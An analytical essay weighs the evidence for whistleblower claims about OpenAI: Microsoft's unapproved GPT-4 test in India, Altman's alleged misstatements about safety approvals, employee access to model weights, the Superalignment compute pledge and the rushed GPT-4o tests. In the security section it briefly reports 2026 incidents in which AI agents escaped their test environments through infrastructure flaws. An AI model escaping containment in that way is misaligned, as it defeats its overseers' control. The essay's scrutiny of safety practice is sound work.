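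In its paper for the British AI Safety Summit, dated 26 October 2023, Microsoft wrote that it had used the joint review process for "several frontier models, including GPT-4". This is compatible with the India test, because by Shaw's account reviewers approved GPT-4 before the launch in early 2023, and the paper does not say that nobody outside the companies had used the model before then. Most readers would have wrongly assumed that nobody had. The paper's passage on launching Bing Chat describes rounds of adversarial testing before a "limited release preview" and does not mention India.

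Microsoft could have disclosed the test earlier. In March 2023, it confirmed that anyone who had used the new Bing preview in the previous five weeks had already tried an early version of GPT-4, Fortune reported. Microsoft did not mention the users in India in that confirmation.

The paper also shows that, by Microsoft's own account, the joint process dated from 2021 and covered a model's first release. This weakens a possible defence that there was no joint board to ask in 2022, which might be inferred from Shaw's statement that a "predecessor" of the safety board had approved the 2023 release. In the second statement, Shaw did not argue that the test had been exempt.

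### How OpenAI's directors found out

The New Yorker, in a passage Zvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*, reports that an employee took McCauley aside as she was leaving a board meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI and later a signatory of the right-to-warn letter, told the magazine that the matter "was kind of completely ignored". The passage calls the model an early version of ChatGPT, but Microsoft's description, an early version of what became GPT-4, is safer to quote.

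*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also reports that Altman did not tell the board about the test. The two accounts may rely on the same directors, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

The omission counts against Altman only if he knew about the test when he briefed the board. Madhyamam reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, which would excuse him. But at least one employee knew enough to call it a breach, so it would be surprising if he had heard nothing. The dates of the meeting and of the first internal message to Altman about the test would show whether he knew.

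At the Senate hearing, Toner cited the India test as something the press had reported, but if McCauley knew about the test while she was a director, Toner probably did too. Toner testified three months after Microsoft's reversal, so her sworn testimony added little to the evidence that the test had happened. She did add a figure, tens of thousands of users, which is compatible with Microsoft's "small flight" because it is a small share of a search engine's users. Bing also only "mixed in" results from the new model, so fewer people may have seen its answers than took part in the trial.

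In the parts of McCauley's deposition for the Musk trial that The Mendocino Voice reported, she spoke generally of resistance to oversight, lies and "repeated crisis events" that stemmed from Altman's behaviour. The newspaper mentioned neither India nor the employee's question, so her version of how she found out is best cited as a magazine account, not as sworn testimony.

### GPT-4 Turbo: a separate accusation

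The second dispute about approval concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper model that OpenAI announced on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. ForkLog, a news site that summarised the New Yorker investigation, reports that Altman told Murati the model did not need safety approval, and cited Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer. It also reports that Kwon did not understand where Altman had got that idea.

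At the trial, Musk's lawyer Molo put a broader version of the claim to Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits. He asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. That question is not evidence for either allegation. ForkLog's account supports only the one about the false statement. Murati may have asked Kwon before the launch, in which case the board may have reviewed the model.

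Someone who remembers the India test could easily combine the two episodes and conclude that Altman launched GPT-4 without a review. A third episode adds to the confusion. In late 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

| | India test | Three additions to GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
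|---|---|---|---|
| When | 2022 | Late 2022 | 2023 |
| What someone allegedly did wrong | Microsoft tested the model without approval; Altman did not tell the directors | Altman told the directors that the additions had approval, when two did not | Altman told Murati that the lawyers had said the model needed no approval |
| Who could confirm it | Microsoft, the directors | Toner; the board's approval records | Murati, Kwon |
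| Status | Microsoft confirmed the test; Altman's part rests on insiders | Reported from insiders' accounts | Reported from insiders' accounts |

According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the documents behind the New Yorker article include memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, so his notes from his time there cannot cover events in 2022 or 2023. Sutskever's memos could, since he collected about seventy pages of Slack messages for the directors in 2023. But he sent the memos as disappearing messages, and the public has not seen the full set. ForkLog's account is also second-hand, so its wording should not be quoted as Kwon's own.

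If Kwon did contradict Altman, that is strong evidence that Altman misreported the advice, because Kwon worked for him and had good reason to support him. It does not show that Altman lied, since he may have misread a casual remark. He might also have had a defensible view of the rules. The companies tied reviews to capability thresholds, and a cheaper version of a model the board had already reviewed arguably did not reach a new threshold. Even then, it would have been inaccurate to attribute that view to Kwon.

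Altman had opportunities to answer the claim, since he gave the New Yorker reporters numerous interviews, according to Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026). In the passages Zvi quotes, he disputes some accounts and says he does not remember others. Neither Zvi's extracts nor ForkLog's summary includes a reply about GPT-4 Turbo, and the trial coverage has only his general defence of his honesty. The lack of a reply is weak evidence against him, because these sources may have left out a denial.

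The Turbo accusation is therefore probably true but unconfirmed. It is also more serious for Altman personally than the India test, because it concerns his own words to his chief technology officer about a safety rule. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

### What a company's denial is worth

Microsoft gave three answers about the tests in India over about sixteen months. In February 2023 it said that the chat feature used "earlier models". In June 2024 it gave its clearest answer, that the tests had used no OpenAI model, but this was false. Soon afterwards it said that they had used an early GPT-4.

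Spokespeople rarely see the events they are asked about, which weakens a company's denial as evidence even though the company usually knows much more about its own products than a former employee of another company does. Shaw was passing on what colleagues had told him, so his denial was hearsay too. His phrase "after more research" suggests that Microsoft had not checked thoroughly before its first answer. Somebody there may have known the truth and hidden it from him, but there is no public evidence of that, and a company of that size could easily miss a small trial from two years earlier.

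The denial still made Kokotajlo's best piece of evidence look doubtful to readers of one Platformer article. *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published the same week, treated the India test as his only specific complaint and noted that Microsoft denied it.

Microsoft's correction deserves more weight than its denial because companies seldom make embarrassing admissions unless they are true. In the correction, Microsoft contradicted its own spokesperson and admitted that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

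OpenAI's response to the same article was too general to check against server logs. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest A.I. systems" and did not address India. Shaw's first answer was specific enough to check, and Microsoft's own records disproved it.

This false denial came from Microsoft, so it would be unfair to hold it against OpenAI, and one case does not show how often companies' denials are false. It does suggest that a denial is good evidence when it addresses the exact accusation and the company says which records it checked, and much weaker evidence when the company issues it to meet a reporter's deadline or it addresses a different question.

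### Why this claim could be settled

Kokotajlo made two kinds of criticism in the same article. He said that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AGI, which no record could confirm or refute because it depends on what counts as reckless. His claim about the India test could be checked, because he gave a company, a country, a year, a product, a model and a missing approval. Microsoft could have exposed any error from its own files and damaged his reputation in the week he launched his campaign, a risk that people who make things up tend to avoid.

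His hearsay was accurate on every point that Microsoft later addressed. He was also careful about what his sources knew, saying that some employees "believed" the model was GPT-4. Both are reasons to take him more seriously when he passes on other specific claims from colleagues. They support his judgements much less, since someone can report one event correctly and still be wrong about how a company usually behaves.

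Kokotajlo presumably chose the strongest example he could talk about, so a single confirmed case shows that a launch could bypass the review, but not that this happened often. He also said, in Roose's paraphrase, that the safety procedures "rarely seemed to slow anything down." Checking that would require a list of the board's reviews and the changes or delays each one caused, which neither company has published.

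### Microsoft's conduct and OpenAI's

Microsoft ran the India test that people often cite as a case of OpenAI skipping a safety review. According to Madhyamam, OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* recounts a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. That warning concerned the Bing chatbot in general and may not have been about India, but in both reports OpenAI was the more cautious partner.

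OpenAI's responsibility begins with the joint board's response. If Kokotajlo is right, the board learned that Microsoft had bypassed it and did nothing to delay the wider release. Testers in India had described the Bing chatbot's strange behaviour more than two months before its launch in the West, so the companies had warning of the problems that made it notorious in February 2023. Some of those complaints may have been about the older models in the test, but a board that existed to catch such problems still had good reason to look into them before the launch.

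OpenAI's directors also appear to have learned of the test from an employee instead of from Altman. He could have reported the breach fairly easily, since the fault was mostly Microsoft's. But Microsoft was also OpenAI's main investor and supplied its computing power, so confronting it could have hurt OpenAI. Toner used the episode to illustrate how internal guardrails weaken when money is at stake. It fits that description well, but it is poor evidence of how OpenAI tested models it released itself.

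## Checking a claim about security: access controls and model theft

Saunders told senators that, for long periods, he or hundreds of others at OpenAI could have stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This claim about access controls is harder to check than Kokotajlo's claim about India because Saunders did not identify the vulnerable system or give a date. OpenAI does not appear to have responded to it directly.

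An outsider has to check the claim against other public sources: a colleague's memo, a newspaper story about a hacker, an unnamed researcher in a consultancy's report, and OpenAI's own descriptions of its security. Much of this material is about a slightly different problem from the one in the claim, so it is easy to overcount confirmations.

### What it takes to steal a model

A model's weights are sequences of numbers in a file, produced by expensive training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. Copying the file is cheap. Anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it can use the model without the company's permission or safeguards. When a rival steals the weights, the developer's lead in basic training "instantly goes to zero", according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report by the consultancy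 Gladstone AI.

An employee who wanted to steal a model would have to open the file and then get it out of the company's network. Access controls are meant to prevent the first step, and limits on outgoing traffic and alarms on unusual copying are meant to prevent the second. The file is also large enough that anyone monitoring the network should notice it being sent out. A flaw in the access controls alone would let an employee read the weights without authorization, but he would still need a way to remove them. Saunders claimed that staff could have both read the weights and removed them.

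Know-how is much harder to protect, because permission systems can't stop experts from talking to each other. Researchers told Harris and Harris that some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

A research company also has trouble deciding who should have access to what. OpenAI's June 2024 post *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes the company's experimental workloads as diverse and rapidly evolving, so any fixed list of permissions soon goes out of date. A researcher who studies how a model works internally needs the weights themselves, not just a chat window. Each extra approval takes time, and Saunders testified that OpenAI was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that slowed research. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* describes the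 same pressure across the industry, where companies let security slip as they try to keep up with each other.

### Staff, hackers and AI agents

Saunders was talking about theft by staff, who already have accounts. Permissions and monitoring are supposed to restrain them. People often discuss this kind of theft together with hacking from outside and with AI agents that leave their test environments, but a hacker starts with no account and has to get past logins and network defences.

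The two problems overlap, because a foreign agency that stole an employee's login or recruited the employee would have whatever access that person had. Loose controls on staff therefore make a successful hack more dangerous, but a successful hack doesn't show that the controls were loose.

The agent incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are even less relevant to Saunders's claim. OpenAI says its models got out through vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure. That does not directly show which employees could copy GPT-4 two or three years earlier, so it does not prove that Saunders was right.

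### What would confirm the claim

Four kinds of evidence would come close to settling the question:

- **Incident tickets.** An internal ticket records when someone reported a flaw and when someone fixed it, so it would test "long periods". A list of the affected accounts would test "hundreds".
- **An audit or penetration test from the time.** Outside specialists who broke in would have written down how they did it and what they reached.
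- **A second engineer.** The best one would be the person who found or fixed the flaw, provided that he did not learn of it from Saunders.
- **An admission by OpenAI**, like Microsoft's about India.

None of these is public. The table grades the nearest substitutes by how close they come to what Saunders said and how independent of him they are.

| Evidence | Closeness to the claim | Independence from Saunders | OpenAI's reply |
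|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo | Medium: weak security, mainly against foreign actors | Partial: the two men worked on the same team | Disagrees with many of his claims; denies that his concerns led to his dismissal |
| Break-in to internal messaging, 2023 | Low: an outsider who did not reach the models | High | Says it fixed the underlying issue |
| Unnamed former researcher, 2025 | Very high: two flaws that together exposed the weights | Unknown: he could be Saunders | The claims "appear outdated" |
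| OpenAI's published controls, 2024 | Medium: the right subject, but no history | High, with an interest in the opposite conclusion | The controls are its own account |
| Reported tightening, 2025 | Low to medium: it came after he left | High, through unnamed people | None to the implied criticism |

### Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave his account in a June 2024 podcast interview, which Patel published as *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said that in 2023 he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later there was a "major security incident", and he sent the memo to a couple of directors. HR then gave him an official warning, and someone there told him that worrying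 about Chinese espionage was racist.

Readers can be confident that he complained while he still worked at OpenAI. Liz Bourgeois, a company spokesperson, said that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised as an employee but disagreed with many of the claims he had made since, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The memo's content is less certain, because nobody has published it and the summary is his own.

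The memo, as Aschenbrenner describes it, only partly supports Saunders. It called security "insufficient" against a foreign intelligence service, but a company could fall short of that demanding standard while keeping its own staff well away from the weights. Saunders described a much more basic failure. The memo may also have covered staff access, since a foreign service could work through an insider, but Aschenbrenner did not say so.

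The two men are also not fully independent. They overlapped on the Superalignment team from 2023 until February 2024, and Saunders may have been among the colleagues who read the memo. Their wording is similar too. Aschenbrenner said in June that managers called security their number one priority but that, when it cost something, "security was not prioritized". In September Saunders wrote that OpenAI claimed to take security seriously but that "internal security was not prioritized". They might well have described the same experience in similar words, or Saunders might have picked up the phrase from Aschenbrenner's well-known interview. Either way, the two statements express a shared judgement and shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence.

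### Why OpenAI dismissed him

Aschenbrenner says the leak OpenAI accused him of was the brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in it, he says, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He also says OpenAI told him the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning," because he already had a warning on file for it.

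Bourgeois said that his concerns "did not lead to his separation". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to if OpenAI was distinguishing the concerns from the way he took them to directors. That distinction would be weak, since the directors oversaw the company and were the obvious people to tell. The written warning and the notes of the dismissal meeting would show which account is closer to the truth, but neither side has published them.

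Some of what he said counts in his favour. He volunteered that OpenAI had also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he could not at first remember whom he had sent the document to. He admitted he could have been more diplomatic and said the company had no obligation to keep him. He also turned down equity worth nearly a million dollars rather than sign the exit agreement.

Other evidence makes Aschenbrenner look less careful. Goldman (2025) reports in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* that several researchers described him telling Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, at a holiday party how many AI chips OpenAI had. Two people said they had overheard it. Both men deny it, and OpenAI did not dismiss Aschenbrenner over this remark. If the story is true, he was casual with the sort of secret he wanted the company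 to guard, which makes the leaking charge a little easier to believe but has no bearing on whether the weights were safe.

He also now has a financial interest in the subject. Soon after the dismissal he started a hedge fund that bets on the arrival of AGI, and by October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. His investors have more reason to believe in him if AI models look valuable enough for foreign spies to want them. He wrote the memo in 2023, before the fund existed, so this interest affects only what he has said since June 2024.

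The reason for the dismissal doesn't establish whether the memo's claims about security were accurate. OpenAI could have fired the employee for leaking even if the memo was accurate, or for criticizing the company even if the memo was exaggerated.

### The hacker in the messaging system

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about the design of its technology from an employee forum, according to two unnamed people familiar with the incident who are cited in the Star's text. They also said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting that April. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and they did not tell the FBI, because they thought he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

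OpenAI has confirmed the core of the story. The company said it informed its board and employees at the time and fixed the underlying issue (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). Its head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that it began investing in security "years before ChatGPT".

This breach is the best-supported security failure at OpenAI from those years, but it is nearly irrelevant to Saunders's claim. The hacker was an outsider who got conversations from the messaging system but not the model weights. If anything, that is mildly reassuring about the models' security, though it is weak evidence of what an engineer with an account could have done.

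OpenAI kept a real breach out of the news for more than a year, until two people talked to a reporter. Outsiders would therefore probably not have heard about an internal flaw that nobody exploited, so the lack of any public record of one is very weak evidence against Saunders's claim.

The date of this break-in fits badly with the "major security incident" that prompted Aschenbrenner to go to the board, though many readers treat them as the same event and the Times reported that he had alluded to the break-in on the podcast. He told Patel that OpenAI fired him just short of his "cliff", the date when an employee's first equity vests, usually after one year. On the usual terms, he would have joined in about late April 2023 or later, after the break-in was over, and he says that he wrote the memo before the incident. Patel's transcript once linked to an item where Aschenbrenner mentions the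 incident, but a footnote now says that the item was not the incident he meant.

He may have started work before his vesting start date, the Times may have merged two events, or there may have been another incident that nobody has reported. It would be a mistake either to cite him as a further witness to the break-in or to infer a second breach from a vesting date.

### An unnamed researcher and two flaws

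The evidence closest to Saunders's claim is a paragraph in the Gladstone report of April 2025. Harris and Harris interviewed a former OpenAI researcher who said he had known of several critical vulnerabilities. One let users do something that is redacted in the published version but included granting access to the weights of the company's most valuable model. He later learned of another flaw, which OpenAI's red team (staff or contractors who attack a system to test it) had found and logged in internal documents and on Slack. In his assessment, that flaw would have let any employee copy weights off the servers undetected.

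These are the two steps of a theft, opening the file and removing it. He said that people had reported both problems to security staff and management, that the problems went unresolved for months, and that he did not know whether OpenAI had ever fixed them.

This account is far more informative than the Senate testimony. It gives a mechanism, a discovery by the red team, a written record and a rough duration, all of which OpenAI could look up. It also fits Saunders's figure of "hundreds". Patel remarked in 2024 that OpenAI had a couple of hundred researchers, so Saunders must have meant most of the technical staff and not one careless team. A flaw open to any employee would explain that.

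The researcher is unnamed. He could be Saunders, who had left OpenAI in February 2024 and was clearly willing to talk about the subject. If so, the paragraph is a fuller version of the same testimony and doesn't corroborate it. If he is someone else, a second engineer supports Saunders's claim, which is then close to proven. Harris and Harris could help without naming their source if they said whether he has testified to Congress. Until they do, a cautious reader should use the paragraph for its detail but count Saunders and the researcher as one witness.

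The other insiders in Gladstone's work don't add much. The firm had already told The Washington Times (2024) about poor security after meeting people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, so that article and the 2025 report share an origin. The brothers write that insiders told them foreign states were "regularly" stealing the weights of leading models, but they name no laboratory and no case, so this should not be read as a claim about OpenAI. One former OpenAI researcher told them that the company did not care about being penetrated because it expected no real punishment, but he added that this was "just my guess". Gladstone also advises the American government on AI security, so it benefits when officials worry about it.

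In *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo quotes OpenAI's reply that it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to". OpenAI added that the claims appeared outdated and did not reflect its current practice, which the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw. The first point is fair because the published text leaves out the technical details. The word "outdated" might suggest that the claims were once true, but a spokesperson who couldn't identify them might use it anyway. Saunders's claim requires only that the flaws existed in 2023, which OpenAI neither admitted nor denied.

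### OpenAI's own account of its controls

In June 2024, four months after Saunders left, OpenAI published its fullest description of how it protects model weights. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* summarises it. More than one person had to approve access to unreleased weights. A tool called AccessManager gave researchers only the permissions they needed, for a limited time. Network rules restricted outgoing traffic, and OpenAI used detection measures that it did not describe. According to Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training*, internal and external teams simulated attacks, and an outside consultancy ran penetration tests.

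These controls are sensible and address both steps of a theft, but listing them does not answer Saunders, who said that staff could have *bypassed* the controls. OpenAI also did not say when each one came into force, and several may have been new. The outside tests could refute him, but the company does not appear to have published their findings. The unnamed researcher said that testers had found a flaw and that the company was slow to fix it, which can happen even with a good testing programme.

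In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its security further. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relays the newspaper's account that the company controlled sensitive information more strictly and vetted staff more closely. Design & Reuse reports that OpenAI also required fingerprint checks for some rooms, stored much of its proprietary technology offline, and blocked systems from the internet unless someone had approved the connection. An employee complained about the new secrecy, saying "you either had everything or nothing".

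The overhaul is only partial evidence that security had been lax. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* quotes a person close to the security team as saying that the DeepSeek affair had made OpenAI "much more rigorous". But DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had allegedly trained its own model on ChatGPT's answers, which requires no access to model weights. The rule on internet connections also sounds much like the traffic restrictions that OpenAI had described a year earlier, so part of the overhaul may have been old. Companies also improve security because they have become bigger targets.

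OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed members of the team that guards against theft by insiders, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. This was an odd step for a company that was worried about its own staff, though it might have been a reorganisation, and a smaller team can be a better one. In its security plan for partner countries, OpenAI says it will keep spending on defences against insider threats, among other dangers, and promises continuous oversight of everyone with access to its models.

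### Has anyone outside checked?

Apart from the unpublished penetration tests, no outside body appears to have reported on whether OpenAI's staff could take its weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND have studied how developers can secure weights, but their work is general guidance, not an inspection of one company. There is also no agreed standard for such an inspection. In 2026 IFP, a Washington think tank, was still recommending that defence and intelligence agencies develop consensus guidelines for protecting weights from theft.

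The security firm CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on the 2026 agent incident and helped validate its findings, but that investigation was about what the models did. Only one detail of the aftermath concerns staff access. OpenAI said it had reduced "standing privileges" in its research environments, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). These are permanent access rights, whereas the company had described time-limited access in 2024, so some permanent rights had remained in place for two years. They may have belonged to software services instead of people, and nothing links them to the model weights.

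### How much of the claim stands

A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023, and Aschenbrenner complained about security while he worked there. OpenAI has acknowledged both, but neither shows that staff could have stolen GPT-4.

At some point before February 2024, flaws probably gave many more employees than OpenAI intended a way to reach the weights of a leading model. Saunders testified to this first-hand and under oath. OpenAI has had several chances to deny the flaws but has talked about its present practice instead. The claim is also not very surprising for a young research company that put a high value on speed, so it needs less evidence than an allegation of actual theft would.

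Each specific detail of the claim rests on one witness. "Hundreds", "long periods" and the mention of GPT-4 come from Saunders. The months of delay after someone reported the flaws, and the ability to copy the weights undetected, come from the researcher in the Gladstone report, who may be the same man. Aschenbrenner's memo makes the general picture more believable but doesn't support any of these details.

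There is no public evidence that an employee ever stole a model from OpenAI, and Saunders did not say that one had.

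## Checking claims about safety staff, computing power and testing time

Saunders's claim about access controls is clear, but each of its details rests on one witness. Several people support each of the complaints about computing power, testing time and staff departures, and OpenAI has conceded parts of the last two. But the company and its critics disagree about what "20%", "cut short" and "safety staff" mean, and each complaint is true under one meaning and doubtful under another.

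### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

Critics say that OpenAI never gave the Superalignment team the computing power it had announced. OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in its announcement. In the opening paragraph, it wrote that it was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". ("Compute" means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.) Further down, it dedicated the same 20% "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

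In the first version, OpenAI seems to promise the chips to the team, while in the second it promises them to a problem that several teams might work on. It does not specify in either version how much is due in any one year. "Secured to date" fixes the base at July 2023, but OpenAI did not publish how much it had secured by then, or say whether chips it had ordered but not received would count. The base matters because the company was growing fast. If its total computing power grew fivefold, 20% of the July 2023 amount would be 4% of the new total, so a spokesperson could truthfully describe the allocation as 20% and a critic could truthfully describe it as 4%.

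Few people noticed these gaps at the time. The South China Morning Post reported that the mission would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. Leike, who co-wrote the announcement, posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### What the Superalignment team received

Leike explained his resignation on X on 17 May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months. He also wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research was getting harder to do.

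He led the team, so he was the person best placed to observe this first-hand. His claim was modest, describing shortages that happened "sometimes" over "the past few months", and he did not mention the 20% or accuse the company of breaking a promise. He may have left out figures because they were confidential.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the Fortune article, draws on half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said that the team drew its chips from the company's ordinary budget, which management reassessed every quarter, and that its share was far below 20%. They also said that leaders routinely refused the team's requests for "flex" compute, meaning extra chips between budget meetings. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and other executives, including Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded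 to Kahn. On this account, Murati, who later became one of the main witnesses against Altman's candour, helped to create the shortage.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it worsened after the fight over Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working with the team. These five regarded him as the only member with enough influence to win it a larger budget. The sixth said the shortage had existed from the start. The team may have lost its chips partly because its leader had lost a power struggle, if the five are right, but if the sixth is right, OpenAI probably never budgeted for the pledge at all. The disagreement makes it less likely that the six had agreed on a story, though they may have learned the numbers from the same team meetings. All six spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both.

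According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not say whether that is a share of the July 2023 amount or of the company's growing total. Even if it is a share of the growing total, that total would have had to grow tenfold during the team's ten months for 2% of it to equal the promised amount. The older hardware makes the shortfall worse because it does less work per hour.

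Sutskever testified at the Musk trial that the team was doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026). No figure for the team's share of computing power appears to have emerged in court.

One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%, and offered three possibilities. The table lists them alongside the company's later interpretation.

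| Reading of the pledge | Share due in the team's first year | Would 1% to 2% have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | No |
| 5% in each of four years | 5% | No |
| 1% or 2% for three years, then the rest | 1% or 2% | Yes, for that year |
| 20% for safety work across the whole company, over several years | None specified | The team's share does not answer the question |

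The third reading helps OpenAI's case only in theory, because it would have left 14% to 17% due in the fourth year, which began in July 2026, more than two years after OpenAI dissolved the team.

### OpenAI's reading of the pledge

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Two months later, five senators led by Brian Schatz raised the question officially in their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), published by Schatz's office. They asked whether the company still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to research on AI safety and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating. Their wording helped OpenAI, because "AI safety" is much broader than superintelligence alignment, the subject of the company's announcement.

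Kwon replied that OpenAI would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety-related research over multiple years, Bloomberg reported. His letter added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team. Altman wrote on X the next day that the 20% was for safety efforts "across the entire company", in a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not plan to keep its promise, so the company could leave it out.

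OpenAI has a point about the team, since its 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute. Its reading is much weaker on what kind of work counts, because the announcement described the team's research as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If testing ChatGPT counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could keep its promise without devoting any new computing power to controlling superintelligence, which was the reason it gave for making the promise.

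OpenAI's Superalignment team very likely received far less than the 20% of computing power named in the company's pledge. Six people said so, one later report gave a figure, and OpenAI has responded by redefining the pledge instead of disputing the amount. It is harder to establish whether the company broke its promise. If it promised the computing power to the team, it broke the promise by May 2024 at the latest. If it promised it to the problem of aligning superintelligent AI, it has until July 2027. If it promised it to safety work of every kind, no outsider can check, because OpenAI has never published what it counts.

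Anyone alleging a breach has to show what was due, to whom and by when, and this pledge did not clearly specify any of these. The India test was easier to judge because it depended on whether the safety board had approved it. But OpenAI wrote the pledge's loose wording itself, in a post that also invited researchers to apply for jobs on the team, and did not correct the simple interpretation for a year. This supports a charge of misleading the public better than a charge of breach.

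The team's quarterly allocations from July 2023 to May 2024 and the log of refused flex requests would show how much computing power it received. If anyone wrote a memo in July 2023 explaining how to calculate the 20%, it would show how much OpenAI had meant to give the team.

### One week to test GPT-4o

On 12 July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, the model it had launched that May. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry the tests to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. OpenAI had promised these tests for catastrophic dangers in its Preparedness Framework, five months before the launch, and GPT-4o was its first major opportunity to apply them. Staff finished the tests in a week, despite complaints.

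One of the three said OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and added, "We basically failed at the process." The party is the most quoted detail, but it proves little because staff expected the model to pass and firms often plan parties in advance.

The article also quotes Saunders, who said he had noticed "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He had left in February, so he was describing earlier products and cannot count as a fourth witness to the GPT-4o tests. Toner cannot either, because she relied on press reports.

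The best evidence came from a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, who confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He said that this was enough time to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed", and that the company was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". He said the team's reaction after the launch was "Let's not do it again."

He also described preparations that the critics had left out. In April, knowing that time would be tight, he agreed a fallback plan with Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

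The fallback plan counts in the company's favour, because it meant the launch date did not commit OpenAI to launching an untested model. It also explains why a party could be booked before the tests. But the plan depended on the tests catching a problem within the week and on reviewers recognising it in the time left. The warning to the advisory group suggests that the date was fixed and everyone worked around it, which matches what Saunders told senators about how OpenAI scheduled safety work.

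Lindsey Held, the spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future.

The senators listed the Post's story among the reports behind their July letter, and cited it again when they asked whether OpenAI lets independent experts test its systems before release. They did not ask how many days the GPT-4o tests had taken or who had set the date. Kwon could therefore assure them of rigorous protocols "at every stage" without addressing the week of GPT-4o testing. Altman announced at the same time that OpenAI was working on giving the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to its next model, but this had no bearing on GPT-4o.

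### What the GPT-4o system card adds

OpenAI published its safety report on the model, the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch, so outsiders could not have used it in May to judge whether the model was ready. The Post's sources and the company agree that staff ran the tests before the launch, so the delay in publishing is not evidence that the tests were late.

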